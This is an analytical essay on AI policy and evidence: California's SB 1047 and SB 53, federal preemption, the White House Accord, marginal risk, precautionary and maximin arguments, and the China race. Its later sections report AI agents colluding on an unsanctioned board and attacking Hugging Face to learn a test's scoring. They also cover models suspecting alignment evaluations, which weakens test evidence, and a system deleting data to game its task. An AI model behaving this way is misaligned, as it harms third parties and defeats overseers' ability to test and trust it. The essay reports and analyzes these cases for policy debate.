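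Wiener offered evidence about what models could do and how fast that was changing, but he did not claim that an advanced model had already killed anyone. Lofgren's standard required a record of injuries. They disagreed about what counts as evidence, so more data of either kind would not have settled the dispute.

Industry Insider's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported that Lofgren and other House Democrats then took the unusual step of urging Governor Gavin Newsom to veto a state bill. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he objected that the bill sorted models by cost, so it would miss smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous and would apply strict standards to basic uses of large ones. He also would not accept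 a law that was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", by which he seems to have meant a study of where AI capabilities were heading.

That is an easier standard to meet than Lofgren's, since a trend can be visible before anyone has been hurt. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the main critique of such demands, nevertheless groups Newsom with opponents who faulted the bill for targeting risks that nobody had observed. That description fits Lofgren much better. She welcomed the veto and said that rules should rest on "empirical data" and come from the federal government (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Newsom asked the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to help with the analysis (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024), but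 his position was harder to satisfy in a different way, because he never said what result would justify a law. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener complained that he had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

In December, Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, turned the objection into a general rule. Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. He argued that governments should go beyond existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what existing computer systems already pose:

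marginal risk = P(harm with the AI system) − P(harm without it)

If the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic is 1 in 1,000 when attackers have only search engines and 3 in 1,000 when they also have an AI model, the model's marginal risk is 2 in 1,000. This comparison is sensible, because a law barring AI models from giving out information available in any library would achieve little. But Casado also describes marginal risk as a new class of risk that demands a fundamental shift in policy, and a model that tripled an existing risk might not meet that definition.

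The choice of baseline matters too. If ten models are released one after another, and each adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk from those already available, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution tiny, though together they add a full point. Using a fixed baseline, the world before any of these models existed, avoids this problem. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, dismisses marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. That seems too harsh, because the test works when the baseline stays fixed.

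For his own evidence, Casado cited earlier warnings that had not come true. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet much stronger models had since run for years with little effect on security, and he had seen no meaningful example of deepfakes swinging the 2024 presidential election. These are fair criticisms of the people who gave the warnings, but the evidence comes from weaker systems than the ones SB 1047 was meant to cover.

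### From SB 53 to the White House Accord

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to disclose safety information about their largest models, Industry Insider reported. The law also protects whistleblowers, lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, and directs a state department to recommend updates every year, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Wiener had dropped the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement and general duty to guard against catastrophic harm, but kept CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, which Lofgren had supported in 2024. New York's similar RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish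 their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Federal politicians were meanwhile trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a broad ban on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), but in December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against such laws. The order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it judged onerous. The Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026). Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed any broad federal override.

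A bipartisan House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on how companies build AI for three years. During that time, large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to comply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft covers any "foreseeable" risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action by a model. Requiring a harm to be foreseeable is a much weaker requirement than requiring it to have been observed. A rival Senate draft would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Democrats won both chambers in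 November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote that it was still unclear what Congress would do about AI and that the states might move faster.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump unveiled on September 29, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee overseeing all three. The signatories acknowledged that the measures might later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text specifies no common auditor or single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating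 ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". In early December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to have their safety teams and auditors in place by the end of the month.

These state laws, drafts and pledges mostly call for disclosure, testing and audit by developers, the measures on which the two sides of 2024 had been closest to agreement. They do not ensure that the public sees the results. The administration had not published its own framework for reviewing the most advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints about this in August, and a coalition asked for the framework's release in September in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

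### The case for a high standard

Five days before Newsom's veto, seventeen academics, including Li, published the best-known argument for demanding strong evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) argues that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. The paper does not define "highly committal". A licensing system or a ban on open models would presumably qualify, but a registry of capable models presumably would not, since the paper suggests that a registry might help.

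The main reason for the high standard is that a badly aimed law can do more harm than good. It may draw the line in the wrong place. Bommasani and his co-authors feared that existing rules based on the computing power used in training did this, and thought those rules had no solid evidence behind them. A law may also create false confidence, as Newsom warned. Such mistakes are hard to reverse. If a law drives developers to stop releasing open models, and small companies that built products on those models close, repealing the law will not bring them back. Large firms that can afford to comply may also lobby to keep a rule that burdens their rivals.

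This argument supports caution about burdensome laws, but the effects of inaction can be irreversible too. A developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Legislators can also set an expiry date for a law. The House draft's audit and transparency duties, for example, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Bommasani and colleagues proposed planning ahead, with a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a specific dangerous capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a condition will ever arise could then still agree on what to do if it does. The central idea of their follow-up paper, published in *Science* in July 2025, is to use policy to produce evidence faster, as Bommasani explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*. Governments could encourage testing before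 release, require companies to disclose their safety practices publicly, and set up systems for reporting harm after release. They could also protect outside researchers from bans and lawsuits. To measure how easily someone could misuse a model, researchers have to try to defeat its safeguards, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service.

Standards for "scientific evidence" also differ between fields. Health officials usually want randomized trials or observational data, while economic policymakers routinely act on theory and forecasts. A politician who demands evidence about AI could mean either kind. If a catastrophe has never happened, no one can supply the medical kind in advance.

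### Biases in the evidence

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but they object to treating the available evidence as representative, because several biases make harms less visible than benefits.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organizational decisions behind it, so outside researchers could not learn from the failure. The episode harmed nobody, but a company would have the same reason not to disclose a more serious failure.

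Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily count how often a model insults a demographic group, and developers can train it to stop, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits in ways that are hard to detect. Standard tests can mislead too. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capabilities.

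Unprecedented harms leave no record until they occur. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and those successes encouraged engineers to discount warnings, though they were weak evidence of safety. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100 per flight, nine successful flights in a row would happen about 91% of the time (0.99⁹). Even if the chance were 1 in 10, they would happen about 39% of the time. A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly consistent with a wide range of risks, especially since each year's systems differ from the last.

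Industry ties are the most contentious of the biases. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organizations by papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023, and most computer science professors in one sample had received money from large technology companies or worked for them. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen academics behind *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, including a vice president at Meta and the co-founders of several AI companies, had for-profit affiliations that the paper did not disclose. The follow-up paper lists such ties. These ties are a reason to check the argument more carefully, but they don't refute it.

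Casper and colleagues discuss only biases that would hide harm, but other biases probably exaggerate it. Casado complains of well-funded organizations devoted to existential risk, and researchers who specialize in dangerous AI behavior have professional reasons to find it. So it is hard to be sure that the published evidence understates the danger overall. Selective disclosure is a problem either way, because the companies hold most of the relevant data and outsiders cannot correct for results they have never seen.

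### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by distinguishing two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because regulators who know less have more to gain from the information those rules produce.

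SB 1047's testing requirement was mostly process regulation, while its duty to take steps against dangerous capabilities was closer to substantive regulation. Lofgren's complaint about missing evidence was a fair argument against that duty, but a much less fair one against the testing requirement.

The fifteen goals that Casper and colleagues propose are all meant to generate information, whichever risks turn out to be real. One is a national institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems, and another is a registry of the most advanced models. Eight more require developers to document particular things:

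- the model's intended uses and basic facts such as its scale
- their own assessments of its risks
- assessments by an independent third party
- plans to reduce risks to society
- monitoring after release
- security measures
- use of computing power
- procedures for shutting the model down

Authorities would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documentation with that of other developers. The last three goals are labeling AI-generated content, protecting whistleblowers, and reporting serious incidents promptly.

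Mandatory risk assessments matter because companies otherwise have reason not to write them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could later show an engineer's worried email to a jury. If the law requires a risk assessment and a court can compare it with a competitor's, having no assessment also becomes a liability. Companies then have an incentive to look for dangers and record how they responded.

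In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked how far seven jurisdictions had met the fifteen goals:

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met or proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

The United States and the United Kingdom had met only one goal, the institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare documentation. The tally gives each goal equal weight and counts whether a rule exists, not whether it works. Brazil's score depends on a bill that only its Senate had passed at the time. The American score predates California's SB 53, which now requires some of this disclosure from the largest developers, most of which are based in the state.

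Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, because the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for a registry but less so for independent assessments and continuous monitoring, which take skilled staff and may expose trade secrets. Lofgren's point about immature science also applies, because if nobody knows how to test for a dangerous capability, a mandatory test may produce a reassuring document that means little. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome of these measures. Developers also worry that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

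### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Critics often compare demands for evidence before regulation to the tobacco industry's defense of cigarettes. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway found a common pattern in the American debates over smoking, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each, companies with a stake in the outcome and their allies promoted contrarian science, publicized disagreement among experts, and told the public it was too early to act.

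The companies publicly raised doubts even though they knew better. In 1969, five years after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". Lawsuits later made millions of internal company documents public, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the major cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that demanding scientific proof is "usually the first reaction of the guilty". Exxon's scientists forecast global warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s on, while the company publicly emphasized how uncertain the science was.

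Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess which of three unattributed quotations come from the AI debate and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The quotations sound alike, but this doesn't show that anyone is being dishonest, because a statement that the evidence is too weak can be false about cigarettes in 1969 and true about AI in 2024. Even Transformer, a newsletter that favored SB 1047, conceded at the time that no AI system had yet helped an amateur design a bioweapon or carry out a catastrophic cyberattack.

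No public document shows that an AI company privately established that its product causes catastrophic harm while publicly denying it. The heads of several AI companies warn about catastrophe more loudly than their critics do, which no cigarette maker did. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* acknowledges this difference from tobacco but offers the cynical explanation that executives who stress how dangerous and difficult AI is make themselves look like the only people able to manage it, and regulators may then defer to them. There is better evidence for two other parallels with tobacco, industry funding of research and selective disclosure. The tobacco companies' internal documents took decades to emerge, mainly through litigation, so the lack of similar documents about AI is only modest evidence that none exist.

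Ozone depletion is a closer parallel for a harm that has not happened yet. In 1974 two chemists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The United States acted on this prediction and banned most aerosol uses of the gases in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Researchers also knew from the prediction what to look for. However, the chemists could describe the reaction and test its steps in a laboratory, and their opponents eventually accepted the mechanism. Researchers who expect a loss of control over AI can point to experiments on training and to some incidents, but they have no mechanism that their opponents accept.

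### Telling a sincere demand from a delaying one

Transformer proposed in 2024 that people who ask for more evidence before regulation should be able to say what evidence would change their minds, and recommended if-then commitments as a way to do this. In an if-then commitment, a developer or government decides in advance what protections must be in place if a model shows a certain capability. The protections aren't required unless the capability appears. For instance, if a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, its developer would have to make sure that even a determined user couldn't extract that advice, and store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it.

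The named evidence must also be able to arrive in time. A documented mass-casualty attack is a clear trigger for regulation, but it comes after the damage. Evidence of a dangerous capability would come earlier, though perhaps still too late if lawmakers only then start drafting a law. Transformer gave the example of a law that takes another 24 months to pass. It therefore called for the law to require companies to have such plans right away, but to let them decide the details.

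A more practical test is whether people who demand evidence also support collecting it, because that requires a concession from them. Bommasani and colleagues pass by proposing more transparency, monitoring after release and a possible registry. Lofgren passes in part, since she backed whistleblower protection. Casado calls for "real, thorough research" on marginal risk, but in that essay he doesn't say who should do it, what companies should disclose for it, or what finding would be enough.

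Consistency is another sign of whether a demand for evidence is sincere. An opponent whose only objection is that catastrophic harms are hypothetical should be more willing to regulate harms that have already happened. Wiener told Lofgren that several of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of that year's bills on deepfakes, discrimination and similar problems. He was not a neutral observer, and companies may have had good objections to individual bills, but a firm that opposes all of them probably has some reason besides missing evidence. Opponents who consider the risk of bioweapons too speculative to justify a law should also apply that standard to predicted harms from regulation, such as companies leaving the state.

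None of these signs reveals a motive, because an honest person may not know what evidence would be enough and a cynical one can name a trigger that will never occur. It is usually safer to judge the proposal by whether anyone will know more a year after it is adopted than to judge the person making it. Newsom's demand looks better by that measure than it did to Wiener on the day of the veto, because a year later Newsom signed a law that requires companies to report.

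### Whether the awaited evidence can arrive

The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, while those who wait for stronger evidence may leave society exposed. The dilemma is easier to resolve if good evidence keeps arriving before serious harm occurs.

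The best case for waiting is the July attack on Hugging Face. A brief independent investigation, published by METR in August, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. This was an observed failure with a real victim and limited damage. It fell far short of mass casualties, but it was the kind of evidence that Lofgren had found lacking. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Two months later, the White House Accord included a specific request that companies ensure their models do not hack into systems unintentionally.

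But the attack did not settle the larger dispute. Christiano thinks it resembles the early stages of a takeover, while Breakthrough Journal blames bad training incentives and poor security. The Los Angeles Times reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state is right, there was no need to wait for the incident before regulating. Incidents also tend to prompt rules against the particular failure that occurred, and the next failure may be different.

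Some evidence exists but stays private. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because it said publication could help other developers speed up. That reason may well be sound, and a company intent on concealment would be unlikely to have let METR in. But a legislator who wants to check the estimate has to trust METR's judgment. Casper and colleagues suggest giving full documents to the authorities and redacted ones to the public. This would solve most of the problem if the authorities had staff who could assess the documents.

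Test results may become less informative. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its results give little indication of how it would behave otherwise.

An invented example shows how much evidence this could destroy. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave when it believes nobody is watching. A well-behaved model always passes the test, and a misbehaving one that can't recognize tests passes 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the chance that the model is a misbehaving one from 10% to about 2%:

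(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.02

Now suppose that a misbehaving model recognizes the test 96% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. It will pass almost 97% of the time, so a pass lowers the chance that the model is a misbehaving one only from 10% to 9.7%.

The institute's figure does not show that suspicion changed the model's behavior. A model can note that a situation looks artificial and still do what it would have done anyway. To test for an effect, researchers would have to compare its behavior when it does and doesn't suspect a test, and with suspicion at 96%, they have few cases without it to examine. Good behavior in the other 4% would be more reassuring, but those cases may be unusual in other ways. Reports of what models do in ordinary use would help, but the companies hold most of that data too.

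## Uncertainty as a reason to restrict AI, or to speed it up

Tests and incidents may not settle soon enough how dangerous advanced AI is, so a government could treat the uncertainty itself as a reason to act. Some people want to restrict AI because nobody can rule out a catastrophe, while others want to build it faster in case a hostile state builds it first.

### Two precautionary principles

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting before anyone has proved a harm. Under the weak form, a lack of certainty is no excuse for postponing protection. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, takes this form, but covers only cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strong form requires protective action, or forbids an activity until its promoters show that it is safe. A group of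 scientists and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 came close to this form by putting the burden of proof on the promoters.

The weak principle only rules out lack of proof as an objection to regulation. A legislature that accepts it may require developers to test whether their models can help people build biological weapons, even though no amateur has yet built one with AI, or it may decide that the tests cost too much. The strong principle would forbid a developer to train a more capable model until the developer had shown the model to be safe. Nobody knows how to show that, so the result would be a ban of unknown length.

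Some American politicians now favor something close to the strong principle. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. In November, Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. He asked whether we shouldn't do "everything in our power" to prevent that, which, taken literally, would mean accepting any sacrifice.

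### Tokson's maximin argument

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, so it appeals to people who think the available probability estimates aren't worth using.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, applied the rule to AI two weeks before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Matthew Tokson is a law professor at the University of Utah. He was answering Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to base policy on. His argument has roughly these steps:

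1. Nobody can calculate precisely how dangerous advanced AI will be.
2. The danger may be catastrophic. Tokson cites a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something equivalent.
3. When a technology carries a non-trivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst case.
4. Regulation reduces the risk of catastrophe, so it has the better worst case.
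5. Governments should therefore regulate now, without waiting until the costs and benefits are easier to measure.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. For step 2, Tokson probably meant the large survey that AI Impacts published in January 2024, and if so, the step is somewhat overstated. A large share of the researchers in that survey, between 38% and 51% depending on how the question was worded, still gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

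Step 3 applies only to a "non-trivial" risk, so somebody has to judge which risks are trivial. Without that limit, the rule would also forbid any experiment that some physicist could imagine destroying the Earth. Tokson argues that experts can roughly estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that developers build AI more capable than people, that it ends up misaligned, and that humanity then dies out. He cites precedents for each. AI already beats people at chess and Go. One system trained to sort data quickly learned to delete the data instead, which was quicker. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

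These precedents clarify the question but don't settle it. Chances of 80%, 50% and 25% multiply to 10%. Someone more reassured by the record of ordinary software might choose 50%, 10% and 2%, which gives 0.1%. There is also a tension in the argument. A legislator who trusts the 10% figure hardly needs maximin, because a one in ten chance of extinction would justify a great deal of regulation on an ordinary expected-value calculation.

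The main difficulty is step 4. Maximin compares worst outcomes and ignores how likely they are. If a safety law cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, extinction remains the worst outcome with or without the law, and maximin has no preference between the two. Tokson called SB 1047 "a small step in the right direction", which is not how anyone would describe a law that made extinction impossible. To get his conclusion from maximin, he would need a measure that removes the catastrophe altogether, such as a worldwide ban that everyone obeys. To defend a law that merely makes catastrophe less likely, he needs a rule that counts probabilities, even rough ones. (Other rules for choosing without probabilities, such as minimax regret, can rank the same policies differently.)

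Tokson also makes the more modest claim that uncertainty about a technology should not rule out regulation. This is the weak precautionary principle, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments must wait for exact numbers. He accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers judged that the benefits it impeded would outweigh the harms. But that judgment requires weighing costs against benefits, which maximin does not allow, and it does not establish his conclusion that "meaningful regulation" is currently the best choice.

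### Irving's coin flip

Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a new nonprofit that does alignment research. He previously held the same job at the UK AI Security Institute, and before that worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, October 3, 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says he doesn't mean the number to be precise, but uses it to convey that several of the most basic debates about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. He thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he wants to pause AI development now.

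Open debate about extinction doesn't by itself imply a 50% chance of it. If half of informed people put the chance at 5% and the other half at 95%, someone who trusts both camps equally will say 50%. If the camps instead stand at 1% and 40%, the same method gives about 20%, though the debate is just as open. How the disputed questions combine matters even more. Irving writes that survival depends on what AI systems can do, what motivates them, and how humans act. Treating each as an independent coin flip gives a 12.5% chance of extinction if all three have to go badly, as with Langosco's airliner, and 87.5% if any one is enough, as with his new program. The disagreement supports a wide range of estimates, and anyone who picks the middle has added a judgment about how much to believe each camp.

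In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Irving said he expects a "phase shift" when AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them. He explained that existing evidence may not apply after that shift, because it all comes from systems that are still below human level in important respects. His example was DeepMind's Sparrow project, where around 2022 the team trained a chatbot that was fairly good at avoiding racist answers to factual questions. When they also trained it to write poetry, it stayed polite about facts but readily wrote horribly racist poems, so its good behavior had not carried over to the new domain. Irving also thinks mistakes about safety are harder to correct than mistakes about capability. A developer whose experiment produces a weak model notices and tries again, but a serious enough alignment failure may leave nobody able to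 try again.

These reasons to worry would hold even if every expert agreed with him. They may not justify a figure of 50%, and one chatbot from 2022 is weak evidence about superintelligence, but a critic can examine them, unlike a number that represents the state of a debate.

Irving's own career gives some support to his claim that the debates will stay open. He told Reed that he and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, sketched this disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought then that a model trained on good behavior would generalize to good behavior as it grew. But if the missing evidence can only come from superhuman systems, researchers would not get it during a pause either, because they would still be studying models below human level. Irving answers that mathematical theory and scaled-down experiments can capture the problems of superintelligence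 in advance. Resolution exists to do that work, and nobody yet knows how far it will get.

Irving admits that a pause would mean giving up some benefits, since stronger models would do more things better and more cheaply. He thinks this loss is tolerable because businesses have barely learned to use existing models and could keep finding uses for them for ten years. He also distinguishes several degrees of action: defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, which any government can build alone; a pause of a few months just before a dangerous training run; and a long slowdown by treaty. The less drastic measures require much weaker assumptions than the treaty does, and a government could adopt them even if it thought his 50% estimate was far too high.

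### When more uncertainty means more expected harm

Climate research offers a more exact argument for caution. In a 2014 paper in *Climatic Change*, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argued that scientific uncertainty, which some people cite as a reason to delay cutting emissions, is a reason to cut them sooner. If each degree of warming does more harm than the one before, greater uncertainty about how much warming will come raises the expected damage.

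A small example shows why. Let x be the amount of warming and let the harm be x². If x is certain to be 3, the harm is 9. If x has an even chance of being 1 or 5, its average is still 3, but the expected harm is

(1² + 5²) / 2 = 13

The bad surprise adds 16 to the harm, while the good one removes only 8. Mathematicians call a curve that bends upward like this convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average input. For the square function, the difference is exactly the variance, a standard measure of spread. Here the variance is 4, so the average harm is 9 + 4 = 13.

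The argument is valid, and its conditions are explicit, unlike those of most appeals to uncertainty. First, the average value of x must stay the same. If a new study replaces a certain value of 3 with an even chance of 0 or 4, uncertainty has risen, but the expected harm has fallen from 9 to 8. Second, harm must keep accelerating over the whole range of x. Climate economists have at least some data on how heat affects crops and health. For AI, it is not obvious what x should be. It could be how capable the systems are, how quickly they improve, or how far their goals are from what their makers intended, and nobody has measured how harm changes with any of these.

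Extinction creates a further problem. Harm can't grow beyond the worst possible outcome (at least for someone who counts only the people who would die), so the argument reverses close to that ceiling. Suppose that harm is still x² but stops at 16. If x is certain to be 3, harm is 9, as before. If x is equally likely to be 1 or 5, expected harm is now (1 + 16) / 2 = 8.5, so the more uncertain future is slightly better.

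The same argument can also support faster AI development. Many people expect the benefits of AI to accelerate too, for instance because each generation of systems would speed up the research that produces the next. If the benefit is x², an uncertain x raises the expected benefit from 9 to 13. If harm and benefit both grow as the square of x, uncertainty widens the gap between them but gives no evidence of which is bigger.

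One argument for giving AI's possible harms more weight than its possible benefits is that people value extra wealth less the more they have, so doubling a rich society's income matters far less than losing everything. This seems right to many people, but it depends on how one values the outcomes, and someone who hopes that AI will end disease and aging may not accept it.

### The race with China

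The usual argument for speeding up AI is that the United States can't risk slowing down, because nobody can be sure how close China is to the most advanced AI, and whoever gets there first may dominate everyone else. This argument closely resembles Tokson's, except that the feared outcome is defeat by a rival instead of extinction.

The best-known exchange on this question took place over three days in September 2026. On the 12th, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with no worse motives could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions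 of dollars in damage.

He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could have used the time. Studying the dangers of advanced AI on the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

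Amodei also accepted much of the race argument. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him saying that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", and reports his condition that democracies may slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If the American lead is nine months, American companies can slow down by up to nine months. But estimates of the lead differ. If it might be anything from 3 to 15 months, someone who mainly fears China will plan on 3 and someone who mainly fears losing control of AI will be tempted to plan on 15, so the uncertainty doesn't favor either of them.

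President Trump replied on Monday in a series of posts. According to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and wrote that the industry's leaders were asking for regulation that could bankrupt them. The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’* quotes another post: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS! We are leading China, and all others". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, sums up his case as the claim that any slowdown would squander America's lead.

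Trump was sure that AI would not take over and that the United States was ahead "by a lot", so he was not really arguing from uncertainty. If he was right about the lead, the country met Amodei's condition for slowing down. He and Amodei agreed that losing to China would be terrible, but disagreed about whether any danger justified giving up part of the lead. OpenAI's Sam Altman sided with Amodei, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Trump's position also proved more flexible than his posts suggested, since fifteen days later he unveiled the White House Accord with its voluntary safety commitments.

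Amodei wants to slow China's AI development as well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against model theft, and argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. A country can slow down and still widen its lead if its rival slows down more. But a three-to-five-year timeline fits poorly with his expectation of dangerous swarms within a year. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

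On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objected to picturing AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the chance depends on how carefully developers train their systems and on whether laws make them hold back, and he thinks the right choices can make it very small. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Instead, he proposed legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving AI, and pacing of the most advanced models.

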